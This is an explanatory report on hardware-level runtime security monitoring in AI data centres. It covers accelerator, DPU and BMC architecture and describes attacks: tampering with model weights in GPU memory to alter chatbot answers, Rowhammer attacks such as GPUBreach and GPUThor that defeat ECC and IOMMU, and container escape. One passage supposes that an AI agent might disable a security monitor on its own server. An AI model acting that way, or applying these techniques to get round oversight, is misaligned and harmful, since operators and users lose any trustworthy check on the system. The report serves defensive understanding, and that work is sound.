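# Hardware-level runtime security monitoring for AI accelerators and data centres

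## The hardware of an AI data centre and what runtime monitoring means

Hardware-level runtime security monitoring means observing the computers in an AI data centre while they work, to detect compromise or misuse. The monitoring may use circuits on the chips, a separate processor or measurements of a physical effect such as electric current. A machine is compromised when an intruder has gained some control over it, and misused when someone with legitimate access breaks the rules, for example by mining cryptocurrency on an employer's servers.

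Ordinary security software runs on a server's central processor (CPU), under an operating system such as Linux. But AI models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, which are chips built for massively parallel calculation. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). The server that sends work to the accelerators is called their host. NVIDIA designs most of the accelerators in use, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei as NVIDIA's competitors.

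A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training. During training, the accelerators repeatedly run the model on large amounts of data, measure its errors and adjust the weights. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, and does not change the weights. The same equipment can do either job, and NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* presents a single data-centre design for both.

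### One request, from network card to reply

When a user sends a question to a chatbot running on NVIDIA GPUs, the question enters the server through a network card. In NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, that card is a data processing unit (DPU), which has its own processor cores and operating system. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* describes a set-up in which all network traffic for the host first crosses a software switch on the DPU's cores, so the DPU handles the question before the host does.

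The request next reaches the host CPU, where serving software such as vLLM splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and groups the request with others into a batch. A language model produces its reply one token at a time, and *Blink* (Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CPU takes part in each step in every mainstream serving system. After every token, the CPU revises the batch, updates its record of which memory belongs to which request, and sends the GPU its next piece of work.

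The CPU sends that work through the driver, the software that translates a program's requests into commands for the device. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, traced the path:

1. The driver writes a list of commands into a buffer in memory.
2. It adds an entry to a queue, giving the address and length of that list.
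3. It writes to a "doorbell", a register on the GPU that signals new work.
4. The GPU fetches the commands and passes each to the right engine, one for copying data or one for computing.

The driver has two parts, and the part that does most of this runs inside the application's own process. It writes to the doorbell directly, without calling the operating system, because such calls take time. This matters for security because host security software usually monitors a program through its calls to the operating system. To capture the commands reliably for a performance study, Yan and colleagues had to modify the other part of the driver, which runs inside the operating system. Their change paused the application at each doorbell write while they read the buffer. A security product on an unmodified server has no such pause in which to read the buffer.

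The tokens reach the GPU by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes host memory without passing each byte through the CPU. Other makers' accelerators also use DMA. *DMA-Latte* (2025) describes transfers from CPU memory to an AMD accelerator, and *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (2025) describes a driver that sets up DMA between the host and a card with a quite different kind of chip.

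With the data in place, the GPU runs a series of GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a program launched on a GPU, and is different from the kernel at the core of an operating system. According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a launch starts many copies of the same code in parallel, often millions, in groups called thread blocks. Each block runs on one of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the calculating; NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 224. *BOOST* (2026) reports that a language model's GPU kernel can comprise thousands of blocks, with hundreds active at any moment. Measurements taken from outside the chip therefore capture the combined activity of many blocks running at once.

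The GPU kernels read the weights from the accelerator's own memory. The serving software copies them there from host memory when the service starts, and *CloakLM* (2026) notes that they stay there for as long as the service runs, read for every token and never modified. A write to that memory region would therefore be suspicious during inference, although it happens constantly during training. The weights of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, take up 670 GB, and each user with a long conversation adds about a gigabyte of intermediate results, according to *BOOST*. A GPU in the GB300 rack has 288 GB of memory, so the weights alone require at least three GPUs.

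When the GPU finishes a list of commands, it writes an agreed value to an agreed address, which signals to the host that the work is complete. The host then has one new token. It starts the next step while it converts the token to text and sends it out through the network card. In a test by Siavashi and colleagues with a small model on one NVIDIA H100, each token after the first took 13 milliseconds on average and the average reply had 463 tokens, so a typical reply would take about six seconds and several hundred exchanges between CPU and GPU.

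This division of labour is a convention, and it may change. Blink is an experimental serving system that leaves the host CPU idle after start-up. The DPU places the prompt directly in GPU memory, a permanently running GPU kernel schedules the work, and the DPU collects the tokens. Its designers wanted speed, but a monitor that relied on CPU activity would have almost nothing to measure while the GPU ran at full load.

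### The computers beneath the operating system

The server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor that the request never touched. Administrators use it to restart, repair and reconfigure the machine remotely. It also collects physical readings, including temperature, voltage, humidity and fan speed (SecurityWeek, *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) describes BMCs as separate from the operating system and able to control a system even when it is shut down. This makes them useful to both defenders and attackers. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warns that an intruder who controls a BMC can run a critical server remotely while bypassing traditional security tools.

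BMCs, GPUs, network cards and DPUs all run firmware, the low-level software that is stored in a component and controls its basic functions. Petrie and Aarne note that a single accelerator typically contains several components with their own firmware. Reinstalling the host's operating system leaves all of this firmware in place.

The DPU is a much more powerful computer than the BMC. NVIDIA's BlueField-4, the DPU in its 2026 Vera Rubin platform, has 64 processor cores and 128 GB of memory, and runs networking, storage and security services separately from the host. Current BlueField DPUs are complex enough to need their own management, so the one in each GB300 server has its own BMC with a dedicated network port.

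### Many accelerators as one machine

Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so operators connect many. Inside a server, the CPU and the GPUs usually communicate over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards, although NVIDIA's latest designs use a faster link. GPUs within a rack exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection. Between racks, network cards use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which extends DMA to another machine's memory.

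The GB300 rack has 18 compute trays, each in effect a server with four GPUs and two CPUs. Nine trays of switches connect every GPU to every other at up to 1,800 gigabytes per second per GPU, and the rack can draw 142 kilowatts. Its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA says is in full production, doubles the speed of those links. NVIDIA describes the 72 GPUs in that rack as operating like one accelerator. For a monitor, this means that a workload, the job the chips are running, may not belong to any single server.

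A data centre of this kind has at least three networks besides NVLink. Petrie and Aarne distinguish a back-end network, which carries traffic between accelerators in different racks; a front-end network, which connects to storage and the internet; and a management network, which links the BMCs. Users' questions arrive over the front-end network. Training puts its heaviest load on the back-end network, because all the accelerators must keep exchanging their results. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 GPUs for 54 days, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs for 56 days.

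### Who shares the building

An AI developer may own its data centre, or it may rent machines from a cloud operator and reach them only over a network. A customer who rents is called a tenant and may share a rack, or even a server, with other tenants. Some tenants rent a "bare-metal" server, which has no operator software beneath the tenant's own operating system. The operator therefore cannot put a monitor on the host, which partly explains the interest in DPUs and BMCs.

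These parties may want different monitoring. An owner watches its own machines for intruders. A cloud operator also wants to know whether a tenant is attacking its neighbours, while the tenant may regard the operator as a threat. Confidential computing uses hardware isolation and encryption to keep a workload's data secret from whoever runs the machine. It can also block the operator's monitoring devices. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA's version as of 2025 prevented other companies' devices from reading GPU memory by DMA. What counts as misuse also depends on whose rules apply. A training run that is proper for a facility's owner may break a tenant's contract or, in the case Petrie and Aarne consider, an international treaty.

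### What counts as runtime monitoring

Runtime monitoring means observing a system while it runs to detect compromise or misuse. The closest established practice is intrusion detection. The glossary entry *intrusion detection system (IDS)* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a service that analyses network or system events to warn of attempts at unauthorised access in real time or near real time. Runtime monitoring is slightly broader because it also covers misuse by authorised users, such as a tenant who may be allowed to log in but trains a forbidden model.

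"Continuous monitoring" usually means something different from runtime monitoring. In NIST's *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)*, it means staying aware of vulnerabilities and threats, with checks frequent enough to support decisions about risk. A monthly inventory of outdated firmware could satisfy that definition without anyone observing a machine while it runs.

Prevention blocks a forbidden act, while monitoring detects and reports it. NVIDIA sells one product of each kind for its DPUs. DOCA Vault refuses a program's request for a file that policy forbids it to access, and DOCA Argus inspects the host and raises an alert. The alert doesn't stop anything until a person or program responds to it. The distinction is less clear when the response is automatic. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitoring system for GPUs that stops a GPU kernel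 if it fails its check.

Start-up checks establish which firmware and software a machine has loaded. An attacker can still corrupt a running program in memory without altering any of the files those checks covered. A training run lasts for weeks, so there is a long time for something to go wrong after a machine passes its start-up checks.

Monitoring for performance or reliability is the hardest of these to tell apart from security monitoring, because it often uses the same instruments for a different purpose. When a GPU is hot and busy, a reliability engineer wants to know whether it is about to fail, while a security analyst wants to know whose work it is doing. Data centres collect far more readings to find broken parts than to find intruders, because hardware fails often. The Llama 3 run suffered 466 interruptions, between eight and nine a day, and Meta traced 78 per cent of the unexpected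 ones to confirmed hardware problems. A security monitor that treated every interruption as a possible attack would have raised too many false alarms on that run to be useful.

### Three meanings of "hardware-level"

People use "hardware-level" for three things that can occur separately.

*Watching the hardware* means using the chip's own activity as evidence. ShadowScope, for example, reads counts of instructions and memory accesses from the GPU while a GPU kernel runs, and compares them with counts from earlier runs known to be good.

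*Watching from separate hardware* means that the monitor runs on a different processor from the one it monitors. Argus, for example, runs on the DPU and reads parts of the host's memory by DMA.

*Watching physical effects* means measuring the computation's effects on its surroundings, mainly the current it draws. Petrie and Aarne mention one way to add oversight to chips already in use, a prototype that measures an accelerator's power from outside.

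This difference affects which components each arrangement has to rely on. The software version of ShadowScope collects hardware evidence with a program on the host CPU, so an intruder who controls the host could interfere with the collection. Its threat model assumes an attacker who stays on the GPU. Argus, by contrast, runs separately from the host but examines the host's software: processes, libraries, open files and network connections. NVIDIA's description of Argus covers host memory, whereas the weights and the results of GPU kernels are in GPU memory.

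Four cases test the definition.

| Case | Runtime monitoring? | Hardware-level? |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus on the host CPU | Yes | No |
| DPU reading host memory for signs of intrusion | Yes | Yes: separate hardware |
| Current probe on a power cable | Depends on its use | Yes: physical effects, and normally separate hardware |
| Signed firmware report at boot | No | Yes, but as a start-up check |

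Antivirus software monitors a running system for security threats, but anyone who takes over the operating system can switch the software off or feed it false information. NVIDIA makes the same argument for moving security to the DPU. The company has a commercial interest because it sells DPUs, but the argument is sound.

The current probe is a security instrument if someone compares its readings with the current that the declared workload should draw. But an electrician may have clamped it on only to check whether the circuit is overloaded.

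A signed firmware report is a form of attestation, which is evidence from a device about what it has loaded. A report made at boot falls outside the definition of runtime monitoring. Hourly reports are a borderline case. An operator could request them on the Vera Rubin platform, which supports attestation on demand. They could reveal that firmware had changed between reports, and to that extent they are runtime monitoring, but they would not show what unchanged firmware and software were doing.

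### The vocabulary of measurement

*Telemetry* is the set of readings that a chip reports about itself, such as power, temperature, utilisation and memory errors. Collecting it adds little overhead because the chip already produces it, but it is only as trustworthy as the firmware that reports it.

A *performance counter* is a circuit that counts events inside a chip, such as instructions executed or memory reads. Manufacturers included these counters so that programmers could find out why their code was slow.

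A *side channel* is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals something about it. The term comes from the study of attacks, where an attacker might infer a secret from a chip's power draw. Defenders can use the same leak to check whether a chip is doing the work it should. The term is used loosely, and Almusaddar and colleagues count performance-counter readings as side-channel signals.

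A *reference profile* is a recording or model of known good behaviour that a monitor compares with live behaviour. Hardware engineers call it a "golden model". A profile has to allow for harmless variation, which is common. When Siavashi and colleagues ran a file-compression program on the same CPU as a chatbot, the pauses between GPU kernels grew from about 1 microsecond to 40, but the duration of the GPU calculations hardly changed. A monitor would have reported an anomaly if its profile were based on the pauses, but not if it were based on the duration of the calculations.

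The *detection rate* is the share of attacks that a monitor flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate activity that it flags. InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview* calls an attack that passes unflagged a false negative. In symbols, with *TP* for attacks flagged, *FN* for attacks missed, *FP* for legitimate events flagged and *TN* for legitimate events left alone:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

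Detection and false-positive rates mean little without each other, since a monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. They also need to be read with their test conditions. ShadowScope reached detection rates of up to 100 per cent and false-positive rates as low as 0 in controlled trials with four kinds of attack on two models of GPU. The share of alarms that are false is different from the false-positive rate, because it also depends on how common attacks are. Where attacks are rare, a monitor with a very low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms.

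## Why AI data centres are exposed in ways ordinary data centres are not

The value of an alarm depends on how common attacks are, which depends partly on how exposed the machines are. Security companies and journalists often write that AI has brought a new attack surface, meaning a new set of places where an intruder could get into a system or do damage once inside. Osborne (2026) makes a broad version of this claim in *AI's hidden attack surface*, writing that a company can't vouch for its AI models unless it can vouch for the chips they run on.

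The claim combines five premises:

1. Security tools on the host see little of what runs on an accelerator.
2. Accelerators have privileged paths into host memory.
3. Each server holds many components with their own firmware.
4. Valuable weights sit in memory across many identical machines.
5. The workload may be an AI agent with authority to act.

Each premise has its own evidence, so someone could accept the one about firmware and reject the one about agents. This section compares AI data centres with ordinary ones, where servers run websites, databases and office software on CPUs.

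### What host tools can see

Companies often protect servers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on the host and looks for suspicious behaviour by programs. According to *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026), these tools monitor the files a program opens, the other programs it starts and its network traffic. That covers most of what an intruder would want to do on a web server, but an AI server does its important calculations on the accelerator, and the driver sends work there without calling the operating system.

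Stojaczyk and Tinoco tested this blind spot with a small language model in their laboratory. They ran the model twice with the same question. In one run, a malicious software library changed some of the weights in GPU memory, and the model gave a materially different answer. The model's file on disk was the same both times. The change involved no file access or network connection, and its only trace was a batch of extra GPU kernels.

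Both researchers work for Stealthium, a company that sells GPU monitoring, and their test is weaker evidence against host tools than they suggest. The malicious library first had to reach the server, and libraries usually arrive as files, which ordinary tools can scan. Stealthium also caught the change, using a sensor that traces each GPU kernel back to the code that launched it. A general-purpose tool may miss activity on the GPU, but a specialised one can detect much of it from the host.

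A change made from another device would be harder to catch. If an intruder altered the weights from the DPU, the host would launch no extra GPU kernel, so a sensor that traces kernel launches would miss the change.

### Paths into host memory

An intruder who controls a device with DMA may be able to read secrets or change a running program, and security software on the CPU may not detect it. A DPU is especially useful to an intruder because it has its own processors and network connection.

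The driver is another privileged path, because part of it runs inside the operating system with the same privileges. A serious flaw in that part can give an intruder control of the whole machine. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the host as the easiest target in an AI system and lists graphics drivers among the software it depends on.

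But DMA is decades old, and disk controllers and network cards in ordinary servers use it too. Those servers have a defence called an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit between the devices and the memory that lets each device reach only the regions the operating system has assigned to it. When the IOMMU is on and properly configured, a hijacked network card cannot reach the rest of the host's memory.

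An IOMMU restricts which memory a device can access, but checking every access can slow the system, which gives operators a reason to relax the protection. It also does not protect the memory that a device legitimately needs. For a GPU serving a chatbot, that memory can include users' questions and, while the model is loading, its weights.

### Firmware in every component

Eclypsium, which sells tools that check and monitor firmware and hardware, says on its product page that one AI server contains dozens of components and thousands of program files. Those numbers are vague, but the general point is easy to confirm. A single tray of NVIDIA's GB300 rack has nine components with firmware, counting only its GPUs, CPUs, DPU and BMCs.

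A flaw in one of these components can expose the whole server. In January 2024 NVIDIA patched a flaw in the BMC of its DGX A100, a server with eight GPUs. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, which measures the harm it allowed, not whether anyone used it. Eclypsium reports that, according to NVIDIA's advisory, an attacker with no password could run code on the BMC and tamper with data. Eclypsium adds that the attacker could leave a permanent way back in through the BMC's firmware, and from there control all the software on the server, including models and their training data.

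Ordinary servers have BMCs too, and NVIDIA's *Security for AI* describes them as something that modern data centres in general depend on. The GB300 rack has 36 BMCs, two in each of its 18 trays, and an ordinary rack with 36 thin servers would have just as many.

Persistent implants were also a problem for rented servers before the AI boom. In 2019 Eclypsium demonstrated an attack called Cloudborne, in which malicious BMC firmware stayed on a rented server from one customer to the next. Eclypsium notes that the firmware survived reinstallation of the operating system. The stakes are higher for AI servers because they are expensive, scarce and, by Eclypsium's account, frequently shared.

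### Valuable weights on identical machines

The cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, or about 33-fold every four years, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI cited by VentureBeat. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of that training without paying for it.

A program in an ordinary data centre usually reads only a small part of a valuable database at a time, but an AI service must keep the model's complete weights in fast memory for as long as it runs. DeepSeek R1's weights, which are public and used here only to illustrate size, take up 670 GB. One tray of a GB300 rack has 1,152 GB of GPU memory, so the rack could hold 18 copies, one per tray. A thief would need to send only one copy out of the building, which would take about nine minutes at 10 gigabits per second or 15 hours at 100 megabits per second.

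By contrast, if the service spread questions evenly over those 18 copies, an intruder who tampered with one would affect about one answer in 18. To change the answers for everyone, the intruder would have to tamper with every copy.

Identical machines share the same flaws, so an attack that works on one can work on the others. The clearest documented case is a critical flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz disclosed in 2025. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs. Several containers can share one operating system, which is supposed to keep them apart, and the toolkit gives the programs inside them access to the GPUs. The flaw allowed a program to escape from its container onto the host, so one tenant on a shared server could have reached the models and data of others. Kerravala (2026) argues in *Nvidia built the AI factory*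 that such a flaw puts the whole industry at risk, because nearly every AI workload runs on NVIDIA's code.

Large ordinary clouds also run many similar servers, and a flaw in Linux can affect more machines than a flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit. Uniformity also helps defenders. Model weights do not change during inference, so an operator can compare each copy with the original or with a neighbouring copy. A customer database has no fixed reference to compare against because its contents keep changing.

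Model weights have one unusual weakness in that people can't read them. A bank clerk may notice a wrong balance, but nobody can look at one number among billions and see that it will bias the model's answers about a particular subject. Stojaczyk and Tinoco's test used this kind of targeted change.

### When the workload can act

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it run programs, send messages or make purchases. If someone tampers with a chatbot, its user gets a bad answer but may ignore it, whereas an agent may act on the bad answer before anyone reads it.

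Eclypsium's main example, which Geller quotes, is that a subtle change to a running model could lead it to write code that weakens checks of a website's identity or uses an unsafe software library. Human programmers make the same mistakes, so a reviewer who found one would have little reason to suspect tampering.

The agent might also be the intruder. CBS News' *Shocking details of OpenAI models' Hugging Face hack* covers a 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An agent with administrator rights on its own server could switch off a security program running there, which is a reason to put the monitor on separate hardware. NVIDIA is marketing a product to address this concern. Kerravala describes its autumn 2026 launch of a safety platform for agents that includes a hardware-based watchdog.

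Still, an agent's authority comes from accounts and permissions that people grant in software. Tighter permissions limit the damage however an attacker gets in, and the attacker may not need to compromise the hardware at all. In August 2026 NVIDIA patched a serious flaw in NemoClaw, its software for running agents, after researchers exploited the flaw to make lasting changes to a model's behaviour. The researchers worked entirely through software, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

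Harmful actions by an AI agent are harder to recognise than those by older automation, because what the agent should do depends on each request. A script that installs updates across a company may also run unsupervised and have very broad permissions, but it does much the same thing every night, so a monitor can compare its actions with a list of expected ones.

### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

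Eclypsium's *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, published on 29 October 2026, describes an attack on a model running on an NVIDIA platform. The research, which Eclypsium carried out with NVIDIA, combines several of the premises in one experiment. CNN reported it first, in Lyngaas (2026), *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

The attack assumed that the attacker already controlled a DPU or a BMC on a server where the relevant protections were off, according to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of the research. From the DPU, the attacker could read and change code and data in the machine's memory.

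The researchers used this kind of access to alter the weights of a running model. One alteration raised the model's estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. Another led it to advise a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and users notice nothing, according to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026). The minute presumably starts once the attacker controls the DPU or BMC, and gaining that control could take far longer.

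Ordinary checks missed the change because they verify a model's file before it is loaded, and the attack altered the copy in memory afterwards. In International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), Eclypsium calls the result an "integrity gap" between the model that passed the check and "the runtime state that is actually producing answers". Attestation often has the same limit. NVIDIA describes it as typically a one-time event at start-up, before the workload receives any secrets.

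Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) goes further and claims that traditional security controls in general cannot detect the attack. That is plausible for a tool that only monitors what programs do on the CPU. But "traditional security controls" is a loosely defined category, and a product that also compared the weights in memory with a known copy might have caught the change.

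According to 何, NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block this route. Eclypsium says those protections work only if operators configure them properly. Both can be right, because the attack should succeed only on servers where the protections are off. The size of the risk therefore depends on how many AI servers have them off, a number that neither company's statement includes.

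Eclypsium has an interest in the result, since it sells monitoring for exactly these components. It also has a business tie to its partner, NVIDIA. In December 2025, Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined Inception, NVIDIA's startup programme. NVIDIA sells the DPUs and security software that an alarmed customer might buy, though companies do not often help to show how someone could subvert their own products. The best independent support comes from two hardware security specialists who reviewed the findings at CNN's request and, Kalaycı reports, judged them credible and worth taking seriously.

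Two changed answers prove that the attack is possible, but they do not measure how reliably it would work, especially on a model spread over dozens of GPUs.

### How intruders have got in so far

Much of this exposure is familiar. Supercomputers have used GPUs since about 2010, and many run different users' jobs on the same machines, one after another. NIST's guidance on supercomputer security already covers the resulting risk. Eclypsium's summary of that guidance includes the difficulty of checking a shared machine's firmware between jobs. Commercial clouds have long faced a similar problem with their tenants.

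The better argument for scepticism is the record of actual intrusions. As far back as 2024, Axios' *Generative AI puts GPU security in the spotlight* (2024) observed that most attacks that cause large data breaches exploit software or a weakness in a company's network. Known cases in the AI industry also involved ordinary software or ordinary access:

- In 2022 an attacker used a fake software package called torchtriton to run a malicious program inside an installation of PyTorch, a library that many AI developers use, as Stojaczyk and Tinoco recount.
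- The US Justice Department accused a Google employee, Linwei Ding, of taking more than 500 confidential files, some on the design of the company's AI data centres, according to Quartz. An employee with ordinary access has no need to attack firmware.
- In March and April 2026 intruders planted password-stealing code in LiteLLM and Lightning, two software packages that AI developers use. Stojaczyk and Tinoco mention both cases, although their own product is for monitoring GPUs.

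A 2025 IBM survey found that 13 per cent of organisations had had a breach of an AI model or application, VentureBeat reports. Of those, 97 per cent lacked proper controls over who could use their AI systems. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of unaffected organisations that lacked the same controls, which might also be high. Even so, it suggests that many victims were open to simpler attacks than those on hardware.

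This record probably understates attacks on hardware, because nobody will report an intrusion through a DPU if ordinary tools can't see it. But the lack of reports is not evidence that such intrusions are happening. Attackers normally take the easiest route that works, which at present seems to be software, stolen passwords or an insider.

An attack that begins in software can still end in GPU memory, as the one using Stojaczyk and Tinoco's malicious library did. A monitor that checked the model's weights could catch a change to them whether it came from a malicious library or a hijacked DPU. It would not help against an employee who copies confidential files. For most companies, better control over accounts and software should come first.

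### What is new

The table compares AI data centres with their two predecessors.

| Premise | Ordinary data centres | Earlier GPU supercomputers and clouds | How new is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host tools see little of the accelerator | Seldom matters, since CPUs do the work | Same blind spot | New to ordinary operators only |
| Devices have paths into host memory | Yes | Yes | In degree |
| Many components have their own firmware | Yes, usually fewer per server | Yes | In degree |
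| Valuable weights sit on identical machines | Valuable data, mostly readable by people | Valuable data, such as secret weapons simulations | In degree for theft, closer to new in kind for quiet tampering |
| The workload can act | Scripts with fixed behaviour | Scripts with fixed behaviour | In kind, but through software permissions |

The premise about agents is therefore the newest and the least related to hardware. Agents make a successful attack more harmful, but they don't make an attack through the DPU or BMC more likely. Covert tampering with weights is the stronger reason to monitor accelerators in particular, because the damage is in GPU memory and checking the file on disk will not find it.

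The credibility of these claims also depends on their source. Yan and colleagues traced the driver's path around the operating system for a performance study and had no security product to promote. NVIDIA's advisory on the DGX A100 is credible because the company was admitting a fault in its own server. Stealthium and Eclypsium, which both sell a remedy, are the main sources for the claims that existing security products miss these attacks and that a typical AI server has an unusually large number of vulnerable parts.

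Some support comes from organisations that don't sell monitoring. OpenAI, which has to protect its own models, put trusted computing for accelerators first in a list of six security measures, according to Eclypsium's summary. University researchers have focused more on the processors themselves. For example, *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* (NC State, 2025) describes an attack on AI users' privacy that exploits the physical hardware running the model.

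## Attacks on a running accelerator and the traces they leave

An attacker who reaches a running accelerator can alter results, steal secrets, steal computing time or take control of the host. These attacks leave different traces, and some leave almost none.

| Gain | Example | Trace a monitor could see |
|---|---|---|
| Altered results | Changed weights or GPU code in memory | Memory that no longer matches the original; extra GPU kernels; memory errors, if the attacker flips bits |
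| Stolen secrets | Another user's weights, keys or text | A large outgoing transfer for bulk theft; often nothing for a side channel |
| Stolen computing time | Covert cryptocurrency mining | Steady load and power with no matching job; traffic to a mining service |
| Control of the host | A GPU program that gains administrator rights | Memory errors beforehand; a process with rights that nobody granted |

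A single technique for corrupting memory, called Rowhammer, has given researchers every one of these gains except computing time.

### How memory repairs a flipped bit

Accelerators keep weights in DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell and packs the cells into tight rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row so rapidly that charge leaks from cells in neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip, even though the program has no permission to access those rows.

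Bits also flip without an attacker, because of radiation or ageing parts. To handle these errors, manufacturers add an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits alongside the data. The code in NVIDIA's workstation GPUs can repair one flipped bit in a block, and can detect two but not repair them.

The 8-bit extended Hamming code is a small code of the same type. It holds four data bits, in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and four check bits, in positions 1, 2, 4 and 8. The memory circuit sets the check bits so that each of four overlapping groups contains an even number of 1s:

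- Group A: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Group B: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Group C: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7
- Group D: all eight positions

When the circuit reads the word back, it counts the 1s again. If group D has an odd count, the circuit assumes one bit has flipped. It finds that bit's position by adding 1 if group A is odd, 2 if B is odd and 4 if C is odd; a total of zero means position 8. If D is even but another group is odd, at least two bits must have flipped, so the circuit reports an error without repairing anything.

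Suppose the data are 0000, which the circuit stores as 00000000. Counting positions from the left, one, two and three flips give these results:

| Bits flipped | Word read back | Odd groups | What the circuit does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 00001000 | A, C, D | Flips bit 1 + 4 = 5 | 00000000, correct |
| 3 and 5 | 00101000 | B, C | Reports an uncorrectable error | No repair |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 00101010 | A, D | Flips bit 1 | 10101010, wrong |

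With two flips, the circuit can't determine which word to restore, because four valid words are each two flips away from 00101000. With three flips, the circuit wrongly flips a fourth bit and records one successful repair. The resulting word, 10101010, has an even count in every group, so it passes all later checks, but its data bits read 1101 instead of 0000. Any three flips in this code lead to the same kind of false repair.

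### From eight flips to control of the host

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU. Tests on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 graphics memory, produced eight bit flips across four banks, the sections of a memory chip.

Flipping a single bit in each of five image-recognition models cut their accuracy to below 1 per cent, in one case from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. One bit can do this much damage because computers store a weight's size partly as a power of two. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which far outweighs the numbers around it. An operator would soon notice a model that gets nearly everything wrong, so this attack suits sabotage better than quiet manipulation.

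All eight flips were single-bit flips, which ECC can repair. NVIDIA therefore advised customers in July 2025 to turn ECC on, saying that this "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). On an A6000, ECC takes up 6.25 per cent of the memory, or 3 GB, and can slow inference by up to 10 per cent. Some operators evidently preferred the speed, since *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud providers that rented out vulnerable card models with ECC off by default.

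In April 2026 three attacks reached the host from the GPU. Two of them, GDDRHammer and GeForge, came from separate teams and gave the attacker control of all the CPU's memory. Schneier (2026) notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that both needed the IOMMU to be off, which is the default BIOS setting. The IOMMU is the circuit that restricts which host memory a device can reach. GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

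The third attack, GPUBreach, worked with the IOMMU enabled. The host memory a GPU is allowed to access includes some of the driver's data. GPUBreach corrupted data there that the driver trusted, and the driver, which runs with the operating system's privileges, then made the forbidden changes. The attacker gained root access (full administrator rights). An IOMMU can log the accesses it blocks, but the GPU accessed only permitted memory, so the log would probably have shown nothing unusual.

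GPUBreach also gave the attacker access to other users' data on the same GPU. Lin and colleagues stole cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. They also altered one branch instruction in the GPU's copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which cut a model's accuracy from as much as 80 per cent to zero. This left the weights unchanged, so a monitor would have to check the code in GPU memory as well as the weights to detect the attack.

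These attacks all required ECC to be off. GPUThor, which the Toronto group published in August 2026, did not. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare its flip rate with those of the earlier attacks on the same model of card:

| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000 | Gain | Protections that had to be off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined model accuracy | ECC |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Control of the host | ECC and IOMMU |
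| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Stolen keys and weights, altered code, control of the host | ECC |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Control of the host | ECC and IOMMU |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Repeated crashes, control of the host | None in one case, IOMMU in others |

The number of bit flips is a poor guide to how much harm an attack can do. GPUBreach got past the IOMMU with 45 flips per gigabyte, while GDDRHammer produced 758 and did not. A high rate matters mainly because it raises the chance that two or three flips will land in the same block, which ECC can't repair.

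### What GPUThor did to error correction

Lin and colleagues tested four memory banks on each of four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, with ECC off. The four banks together hold half a gigabyte on the A6000 and a quarter of a gigabyte on the others. From these results, they projected between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. The highest rate is about two-thirds of the 550,000 per gigabyte for Blacksmith, a strong attack on CPU memory.

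Of those flips, 387 pairs and two triples each fell within a single 16-byte block, the size that the researchers think NVIDIA's ECC protects. Both triples were on the A5000. ECC should detect the pairs but be unable to correct them, and it should miscorrect the triples, leaving wrong values.

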